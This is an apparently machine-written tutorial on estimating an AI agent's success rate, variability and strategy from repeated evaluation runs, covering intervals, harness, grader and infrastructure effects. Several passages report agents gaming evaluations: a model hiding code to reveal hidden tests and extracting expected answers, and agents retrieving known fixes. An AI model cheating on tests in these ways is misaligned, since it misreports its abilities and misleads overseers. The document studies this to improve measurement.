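# Estimating an AI agent's success rate, variability and strategy from its runs

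## What is being estimated, with an example evaluation

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model pursues a goal by calling software tools, reading what they return and choosing its next step. Companies use agents to repair code, change bookings and answer customers. To learn how well an agent does such work, evaluators give it test tasks and count the ones it completes. The same agent given the same task twice may act differently and succeed only once. Evaluators therefore see only a sample of the agent's behaviour, and from it they have to infer how often the agent would succeed over many attempts, how much its results vary and what strategy it follows.

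### A refund, from request to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for customer-service agents. Part of it is set in an imaginary online shop. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis has received an order and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. She prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both figures. The agent starts with the shop's written rules and tools for reading and changing its records, but it must learn what she wants by talking to her. A second language model plays her from a script hidden from the agent. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the right outcome is a refund for the bottle and no other change to the records.

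All of that makes up one *task*, a fixed test item with an instruction, a starting state and a success criterion. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a larger benchmark of business work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, they write a task as x = (b₀, g, T, U, C), where b₀ is the starting state of the records, g the user's goal, T the available tools, U the rule by which the simulated user behaves, and C a set of checks that the agent cannot see. The script for Davis makes her sad, in debt and very brief. Making her talkative or changing the price of the bottle would create a *variant*, a version of the task with the same goal but different wording, values, starting state or user behaviour.

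The *agent* consists of a language model and a *harness*. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and harness together.

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action at each turn, based on what has happened so far. Li and colleagues write this history as hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), where each o is something the agent observed (a message from Davis, a record that a tool returned) and each a is something it did. Given a history, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next action. The customer's script and any records the agent has not looked up do not affect these probabilities until an action reveals them. Yao and colleagues also use "policy" in an unrelated sense, to mean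 the shop's rule book.

A *run* is one attempt by the agent at the task, from a fresh start to a graded end. The *trajectory* is the full record of that run, made up of the agent's messages and actions and the environment's replies. In one run of the Davis task, the agent might find the order, work out both savings, report them and process the return. In another, it might exchange the chair as soon as Davis mentions it, after which the shop's rules forbid the return. The evaluator's software restores the original records before each new run, because a refund left over from an earlier run would change the task.

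The *grader* is the program, model or person that marks a run as a success or a failure. For the Davis task, it is a program that compares the final records with the expected ones and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". A run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The agent may look up anything and phrase its messages as it likes. Grading by program is quick and consistent, but Yao and colleagues concede that an agent still passes if it breaks the shop's rules by issuing the refund without first asking Davis to confirm.

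### Success as a random draw

A language model normally writes a reply by sampling from the probabilities it computes for possible continuations of the text, so the same prompt can produce different replies. In τ-bench, the simulated customer's words are sampled in the same way. A small early difference, such as one extra question, changes the agent's next input and therefore what it does next, so runs of the same task can take different courses and some end in failure.

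The *success probability*, θ, is the true chance that one run of this agent on this task succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it as an average over all the trajectories that the agent might produce (they write ρ for θ, and call tasks "instances" and runs "samples"):

θ(x) = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x)

Here x is the task, y is a trajectory, π(· | x) gives the probability of each trajectory on that task, and r(x, y) is the grader's mark, 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If the agent could attempt the task forever, θ would be the share of runs that passed. Each run is a Bernoulli draw, like the toss of a weighted coin that lands heads with probability θ. The value of θ is fixed but unknown, and only the outcomes vary. The evaluator estimates θ using the *pass rate*, the share of observed runs that pass.

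This definition holds for one model, one harness, one task and one grader. Change any of them and θ may change as well.

The harness can greatly affect an agent's score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments with a harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to retained reasoning and condensed history. A score quoted for "GPT-6 Astra" is therefore incomplete unless it names the harness. These scores are for the whole benchmark and are not values of θ for any one task.

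An estimate of an agent's success is hard to interpret without its grading rule. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, tried to estimate a "time horizon" for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent had cheated in some runs. METR's standard method counts those runs as failures and gives about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours with a very wide margin of error. These estimates describe the same behaviour and differ only in how they treat the runs with cheating. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement.

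Graders can also be wrong about particular runs. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's rules and served the customer better than the expected answer would have. The run was graded as a failure. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits of the original τ-bench found faults in both the tasks and the grading. With more runs the pass rate converges to θ, but θ is only the rate at which this grader passes this agent. If the grader is bad, θ may be a poor measure of how often the agent succeeds, however precisely it is estimated.

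### One task, one benchmark, one population

An evaluator with results from many tasks could be estimating any of three quantities. A developer who wants to fix the refund procedure needs θ for a single task. Someone checking whether this month's agent does better than last month's on the same tests needs the mean of θ over a fixed benchmark. A shop deciding whether to let customers use the agent needs the mean of θ over a *task population*, the wider set of tasks that will come up, with each task weighted by how often it comes up.

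An example from Milletarì and Kundu shows how far these can diverge. A population contains two tasks. The agent succeeds on one with probability 0.2 and on the other with probability 0.8, and the harder task makes up three quarters of the demand. The population mean is

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35

Now suppose a benchmark contains each of these tasks once and weights them equally. Its mean is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.50. With more runs of the benchmark, the pass rate would converge to 0.50, not to the population mean of 0.35. The population mean depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. If the easier task came to make up three quarters of the demand, the population mean would rise to 0.65 even if the agent stayed the same.

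*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the average for the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and the average for the population "generalized accuracy". The US standards institute NIST published the work, and NIST's *New Report* adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Researchers often publish scores without saying which of the two they mean.

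To generalize from the benchmark to the population, an evaluator needs to know or assume how the benchmark's tasks were chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that they are random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it is optimistic for many benchmarks, since people usually write or select test tasks by hand. Milletarì and Kundu, who make a similar assumption, warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. In the Thinkingbox results, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs over the whole benchmark, which spreads 507 tasks about evenly over five lines of business, but it passed 80.7% in retail and 50.0% in travel bookings. The overall rate therefore averages over the wrong mix of tasks for a hotel chain.

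### Variance, standard error and the 95% interval

*Variance* measures spread as the average squared distance of values from their mean. In the two-task population, the values of θ are 0.2 and 0.8 around a mean of 0.35, so the variance is 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.0675. This is the *between-task variance*, τ², which measures how much the true success probabilities differ from task to task. Outcomes also vary between runs of the same agent on the same task, and this variation is called *execution noise*. For example, where θ is 0.8, four runs in five score 1 on average and the rest score 0.

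Because of such variation, an estimate will usually miss its target by some amount. The *standard error* is the typical size of that miss across repeated evaluations. Miller computes the usual *95% interval* as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For Claude Opus 5 on Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues report 66.50% with a standard error of 1.91 points, so the interval runs from about 62.8% to 70.2%. The closest competing model, GPT-5.4, scored 65.36% with a standard error of 1.63 points, so Li and colleagues do not treat the difference as real. The "95%" means that if evaluators repeated the evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the target.

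The meaning of "repeating the exercise" depends on the target. If the target is the mean over a fixed benchmark, a repetition consists of fresh runs on the same tasks, and with enough runs the standard error shrinks towards zero. If the target is the mean over a population of tasks, a repetition also uses fresh tasks. Intervals for the population mean are wider because some uncertainty would remain even if the evaluator knew θ exactly for every task in the benchmark.

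### Forty tasks, ten runs each

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a shop tests a help-desk agent on 40 tasks and runs each task 10 times. It keeps the model, harness and grader fixed and restores the records before every run. The size is modest but realistic. Anthropic advises teams new to evaluation to start with 20 to 50 tasks, while Thinkingbox uses 10,140 runs per model. The results are as follows.

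| Successes in 10 runs | Number of tasks | Successes in total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 9 | 8 | 72 |
| 7 | 6 | 42 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **All tasks** | **40** | **252** |

The agent succeeded in 252 of 400 runs, a pass rate of 63%. A score table would normally show only that rate, but very different agents could have the same total. One agent might succeed in 6 of 10 runs on 28 tasks and 7 of 10 on the other 12. Another might solve 25 tasks every time, one task twice and the remaining 14 never.

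The 63% figure alone therefore leaves most of the shop's questions unanswered. Which tasks does the agent fail, and do they have anything in common? If a customer's request succeeds today, will the same request succeed tomorrow, and would a second attempt fix a failed one? How does the agent reach its successes, given that the grader may have checked only the final records? Customers will also bring requests that are not among the 40 tested. For which of those, if any, is 63% a fair estimate?

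## What changes between runs and what must be held fixed

Ten runs of a task estimate a single θ only if all ten are runs of the same test. Some differences between runs come from the agent, and customers will see those too, while others come from the test setup. An evaluator can fix a source of variation at one setting, randomise it so that the pass rate averages over it, or record it and check afterwards whether it mattered. These choices help define θ, because the estimate averages over whatever varied and applies only to the settings that were held fixed.

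### Sampling and rounding

Language models sample their replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that each draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but is determined entirely by a starting number called the seed. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours tokens the model scores highly. At temperature 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

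The evaluator should fix the temperature at the value customers will get and let the draws vary. Temperature is part of the agent, so setting it to 0 to remove noise can change θ. Fixing the seed could also remove noise, but if it worked perfectly, ten runs would give ten copies of one trajectory, and the evaluator would learn nothing about the others the agent might produce.

Even at temperature 0, runs can differ because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. A model server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's shape affects the order in which the hardware adds. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a last-digit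 difference can change which token scores highest when two scores are nearly equal. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of this variation to changes in server load, which change the batch size.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how engineers can remove the batch effect by rewriting the server's arithmetic so that its order does not depend on the batch. This helps someone who runs their own server and wants to replay a trajectory exactly. An evaluator using a hosted model usually can't do this, and the hardware may change between requests, but they can still fix the model version and record the provider and time of each run. Batch effects can stay in the test, since real customers' requests will share batches too.

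### Sixty thousand runs on software repairs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this variation changes a benchmark score. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported problem in a software project and automated tests grade the result. The three models were Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They tested each model with two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and ran each pair at its recommended temperature and at 0, which made 12 configurations. They completed ten sweeps of the benchmark per configuration, each sweep being one run of every task, and collected 60,000 trajectories in total.

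The table gives the mean score over ten sweeps, with the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) in brackets.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
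| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Researchers commonly publish the score from a single sweep. In these experiments, the best and worst of ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who ran one sweep before changing the agent and one after could see a gain of 3 points even if the change had no effect.

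At temperature 0, the standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and stayed the same in the other two. Ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this does not prove that temperature 0 makes agents more variable. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's mean score by 11 points with one harness and 15 with the other. Changing the harness had an even larger effect on Devstral-2, which scored 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. The limit on tool calls may be part of the reason, since nano-agent allowed 500 per run and R2E-Gym only 100, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

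Chance on each task can produce a spread of this size. If an agent had a 31.4% chance of success on every one of 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.314 × 0.686 / 500), or about 2.1 points. The observed figure of 1.0 is smaller, as expected when the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. A score varies more when there are fewer tasks. In the shop's example, if we take each observed pass rate as the true θ, the sum of θ(1 − θ) over the 40 tasks is 4.12, so one sweep would have a standard deviation of √4.12 / 40, or about 5 points.

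OpenAI has since found fundamental flaws in SWE-bench Verified's design and signs that its contents had leaked into training data. These problems cast doubt on the scores as measures of skill, but they matter less for the spread between sweeps, because every sweep used the same tasks and tests.

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the divergence but did not prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32.

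In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B had to change Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator`, the component that splits a long list into pages. At temperature 0, it wrote the same first 93 tokens in both runs. At token 94, the first run turned to searching for the component and the second to checking Django's source code. The first then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. The first found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second examined the code more widely and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the early difference in wording. However, the first run misplaced the code later, and nobody tested whether it could still have succeeded from token 94.

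### Tools, networks and machine limits

Fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page from changing or a database from failing to respond. Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots, simulated services or recorded tool replies to control this variation. The shop already restores its order records before each run, and it can also set the clock to the same date. Recorded replies are less flexible, because an agent may make a call that nobody recorded. If the shop's real payment service sometimes fails, a test in which it always works will overstate the agent's success rate. The evaluator should simulate failures at random, at about the real rate, and log each one.

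Network access needs a fixed rule because it can change what a task tests. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, built another agent to audit trajectories on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. Cursor found that in 63% of its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix rather than worked it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version histories and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These are a vendor's own figures, and the restrictions may also have removed legitimate help. Even so, scores with and without open access estimate different values of θ.

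Memory and processor limits can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The strictest setting stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. From the strictest to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of runs, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

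The success rate rose mostly after the cap was raised beyond three times the recommended amount. Raising it to that level cut infrastructure errors to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely cut errors by a further 1.6 percentage points and raised success by almost 4, which is more than preventing crashes can explain. The agent could now also use approaches that need a lot of memory. On a statistical modelling task, for instance, some models began by installing a large set of data-science tools and ran out of memory before writing any solution, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less.

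The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. The engineers ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory. They recommend guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and setting a higher limit at which the system stops the run. For Terminal-Bench, a limit of three times the recommended amount removed most accidental crashes without making the test measurably easier. An evaluator should fix and publish both memory settings, along with any time limit.

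A slow network can also make a run fail by pushing it past its time limit. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, although they did not measure the effect formally. Doing every run at the same hour would measure the pass rate only for that hour. Spreading runs over different times and days averages over the variation, and recording when each run happened lets the evaluator look for a pattern.

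### The simulated customer

The agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent averaged 67.0% over three sweeps with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% over three sweeps with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could not tell whether the newer model was better at playing customers or had seen the benchmark in training.

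They then asked people to play the customers on 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels corresponded to GPT-4o passing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of five earlier runs with a simulated customer, an average of 50%. With participants in the United States, it passed 45.2%. The overall averages differed by only about 5 points, but the results at each level differed by about 15 points on average. With people, the agent passed 30.8% of the time on tasks with no earlier successes, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had earlier passed three runs in five. Selecting tasks by their earlier results may explain part of the gap on the tasks with no successes, since an agent with a true 30% chance of passing still fails five times in a row about one time in six, but it does not readily explain the drop on the tasks with three.

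The agent's success rate also varied with the customer's dialect. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The error in a simulated score therefore depends on both the task and the customer, so adding the same correction to every simulated score would be unsafe.

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people across 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, tended to give all their information at once and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. The paper describes this as an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate above its rate with real people. To compare two versions of an agent, an evaluator should use the same simulator and script for both and let the simulator's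 words vary between runs. To predict success with real customers, they also need some conversations with real people.

### Keeping runs independent

Two runs are independent if, given θ, knowing the result of one does not help predict the result of the other. The chance that both succeed is then θ². Later calculations assume independence and count ten runs as ten pieces of evidence, but ten runs that influence one another provide less evidence than that.

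Restoring the records and files before each run removes one way that a run can affect the next. The agent's memory must also start the same each time. An agent that saves notes about Mei Davis's order and reads them in its next run is practising, so its tenth result does not estimate the same θ as its first. If the deployed agent keeps notes, the evaluator can load the same fixed set before every run. If a cache returns a stored reply to a repeated request, the evaluator may count one draw many times.

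Runs can also fail together even when they don't affect each other. If the shop completes all ten runs of a task in one evening, an outage at the model provider can make several of them fail. Running each task once a day for ten days, in a random order, would limit a one-evening outage to one run of each task. The outage would still affect many tasks that day, so the evaluator should record the date of each run.

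Evaluators should decide how to count crashed runs before they see the results. Suppose 20 of the shop's 148 failed runs were crashes. Counting them as failures gives a success rate of 252 / 400, or 63%, while discarding them gives 252 / 380, or about 66%. Discarding them is reasonable if the agent had nothing to do with the crashes, as when a server fails before the agent acts. It is misleading if the agent crashed the machine by using too much memory, because that behaviour is part of its performance. The shop might replace runs that fail before the agent acts, count crashes caused by the agent as failures, and report every other crash separately.

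Crashes can be hard to see in a table of final answers. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Existing labels attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting runs ended by the harness separately from agents' own errors.

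### Deciding what counts as success

Cheating raises a similar problem, and it had larger consequences in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

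METR's three estimates of the model's time horizon differ in their uncertainty as well as their size:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves the task within the rules. This may understate what the model can do, since it might have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes the test by any means. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several especially informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

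An evaluator should therefore choose the main rule before the test and keep the original trajectories so that others can apply a different rule. METR also notes that prompts and task wording may affect how often a model cheats, so the evaluator should hold those fixed too.

### Correcting the grader's mistakes

A clear rule still leaves the problem of a grader that applies it wrongly. Suppose a grader passes 95% of truly successful runs and also wrongly passes 10% of failed ones. If the true success rate is θ, the expected pass rate p is the sum of the correct and the mistaken passes:

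p = 0.95θ + 0.10(1 − θ) = 0.10 + 0.85θ

Rearranging gives θ = (p − 0.10) / 0.85. If the grader passes 12% of runs, the true success rate is about (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 2.4%. Most of those passes are grading errors, because this grader would pass 10% of runs even if the agent always failed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the general form, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

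θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of true successes that the grader passes, and q₀ is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. With the rates above, the measured success rate is too high when the true rate is below two thirds and too low when it is above. Correcting for this would change the shop's 63% only slightly, to (0.63 − 0.10) / 0.85, or about 62.4%.

The formula requires q₀ and q₁. To estimate them, an evaluator can have people carefully label a small set of runs and compare their labels with the grader's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used a language model to judge whether pairs of items were similar. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its judgments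 on 65,704 pairs.

The grader's error rates are also estimates, which makes the corrected success rate less certain. Suppose the 12% came from 400 independent runs and the error rates from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected 2.4% a standard error of about 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-pass rate. Labelling 400 failures instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to about 2.6 points, but labelling more successes would hardly help. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first to learn which kind of label helps more.

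It may not be possible to correct for a poor grader's errors. The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.85 here but approaches zero as the grader approaches guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate then becomes unstable. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checking transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had identified. If such a checker reports no defects, the true defect rate could still be high, and only independent labels can show whether it is.

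*Prediction-powered inference* offers another way to combine a few trusted labels with many cheap grades. As Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out, it takes the cheap grader's average on a large sample and adds its average error on a small one. Suppose staff at the shop check 50 runs chosen at random and pass 30, while the program had passed 33. The program passed 219 of the other 350. The corrected rate is

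219/350 + (30 − 33)/50 = 0.626 − 0.060 = 0.566

or about 57%. If staff and program disagreed on five of the 50 runs, and all the runs are independent draws, the standard error is about 5.1 points. Using only the 50 staff grades would give 60% with a standard error of 6.9 points. The cheap grades therefore add useful information even though some are wrong.

The two corrections depend on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference requires new labels for each agent, and the labelled runs must be representative of the runs under test. The Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse old labels, and Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the mix of successes and failures changes, provided the grader's two error rates stay the same. A new agent can break that condition by fooling the grader in a way that earlier agents never tried. The old labels will then understate the false-pass rate, so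 the shop should have staff check some of the new agent's passes before reusing the old labels.

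## The success rate on one task, from one run or many

The simplest way to test an agent on a task is to run it once. If the agent passes, θ must be above zero, but the evaluator learns almost nothing else. The exact 95% interval for θ, explained below, is 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is 2.5% because an agent that succeeds one time in forty passes a single run just often enough for the interval to include its success rate. If the agent fails, the interval is 0% to 97.5%.

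### When one success is enough

One success is sometimes enough to answer the question. A mathematician who wants a proof of a conjecture needs only one correct proof, however many attempts failed before it. A security team that asks whether an agent can break into a test system has its answer after the first break-in. Because graders sometimes pass failed runs, a person should check the successful run before anyone relies on it.

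The shop needs a success rate, because each customer depends on a single run. An agent that sometimes succeeds at a task can still be far from dependable. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated each model's time horizon at 80% success as well as at the usual 50%, and the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

A few failures don't show that an agent is incapable of a task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), researchers tested changes to a small coding agent. The original version failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. But an agent with a success rate of θ = 0.1 fails eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Two modified versions later solved 7 of those 83 tasks at least once, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs. The researchers did not attribute these successes to the modifications, because the original agent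 could have produced a few with more runs.

Evaluators with a small budget often run every task once. Suppose an agent passes 20 of 40 tasks this way. It might always pass those 20 and always fail the others, so running all 40 again would give the same score. Or it might have an even chance on every task, and the score would then vary between runs of the benchmark with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Because the results look identical in both cases, *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves, a valid interval for the benchmark mean must be wide enough to allow for either. Repeated runs of the same tasks can tell the two cases apart.

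### From a count to an interval

If the runs of a task are independent and share the same θ, the number of passes follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k passes in n runs is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The part in square brackets counts the orders in which k passes and n − k failures can occur. With θ = 0.9 and ten runs, the agent passes all ten 35% of the time, exactly nine 39% and exactly eight 19%. So about a third of ten-run tests will show no failures on a task where the agent fails one customer in ten.

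An interval reverses this reasoning, going from the observed count to the values of θ that could plausibly have produced it. Applied to a pass rate p, the usual 1.96 standard errors either side give the *normal interval*:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The normal interval works well with many runs and a middling pass rate. With 9 passes in 10, it extends from 71% to 109%. With 10 in 10, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. *VoLo* (2026), a robotics study, uses the rule of thumb that the normal interval is unreliable when np(1 − p) is below 5. With ten runs, np(1 − p) is at most 2.5, so the interval is always unreliable by this rule.

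If θ is 0.9, the normal interval from ten runs contains it only 65% of the time, mostly because it misses whenever the agent passes all ten. In *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results from known success rates, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 data points each. On small samples, the normal interval contained the true rate much less often than its stated level implies. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead.

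The *Wilson interval* contains every θ for which the observed pass rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that θ instead of from the pass rate. For example, θ = 0.6 gives a standard error of 15.5 points over ten runs. A pass rate of 90% is 1.94 standard errors away, so 0.6 is just inside. With z = 1.96, the endpoints are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

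The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, also called the exact interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the θ at which a result at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the θ at which a result at least as low has a 2.5% chance. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the value of θ, but it is usually wider than it needs to be.

The *Beta posterior* is a distribution over θ, found by using the test results to update a prior, the distribution that describes what the evaluator believed about θ before the test. If the prior makes every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the posterior after k passes in n runs is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The middle 95% of the posterior is a *credible interval*, which contains θ with probability 95%, given that prior and the binomial model.

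Here are all four intervals, in per cent, for the six results in the shop's evaluation:

| Passes in 10 runs | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Beta, uniform prior |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100 to 100 | 72.2 to 100 | 69.2 to 100 | 71.5 to 99.8 |
| 9 | 71.4 to 108.6 | 59.6 to 98.2 | 55.5 to 99.7 | 58.7 to 97.7 |
| 7 | 41.6 to 98.4 | 39.7 to 89.2 | 34.8 to 93.3 | 39.0 to 89.1 |
| 5 | 19.0 to 81.0 | 23.7 to 76.3 | 18.7 to 81.3 | 23.4 to 76.6 |
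| 2 | −4.8 to 44.8 | 5.7 to 51.0 | 2.5 to 55.6 | 6.0 to 51.8 |
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 27.8 | 0 to 30.8 | 0.2 to 28.5 |

For a fixed number of runs, the confidence interval depends only on the number of successes. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robotics study with ten trials per method and task, therefore prints one list of Wilson intervals for 0 to 10 successes and uses it for every result.

At the extremes, the intervals in the last three columns are much closer to one another than to the normal interval. Wilson is a sensible default. The exact interval suits a decision that needs guaranteed coverage, and the Beta posterior suits an evaluator with real prior information, such as results from an earlier version of the agent. With any of these three, ten passes in ten are compatible with failing more than one customer in four. Each 95% interval may miss the true success rate up to 5% of the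 time, so the shop should expect as many as two of its 40 intervals to be wrong.

### How many runs a given precision needs

To plan a test, an evaluator can set the half-width of the normal interval equal to the largest acceptable margin m and solve for the number of runs:

n = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / m²

The answer depends on θ, which nobody knows yet. The cautious choice is θ = 0.5, where outcomes vary most.

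| Margin | Runs needed if θ = 0.5 | Runs needed if θ = 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| ±10 points | about 96 | about 35 |
| ±5 points | about 385 | about 140 |
| ±1 point | about 9,600 | about 3,460 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. The figure of 35 is only a rough guide because it doesn't meet the rule of thumb for using the normal interval.

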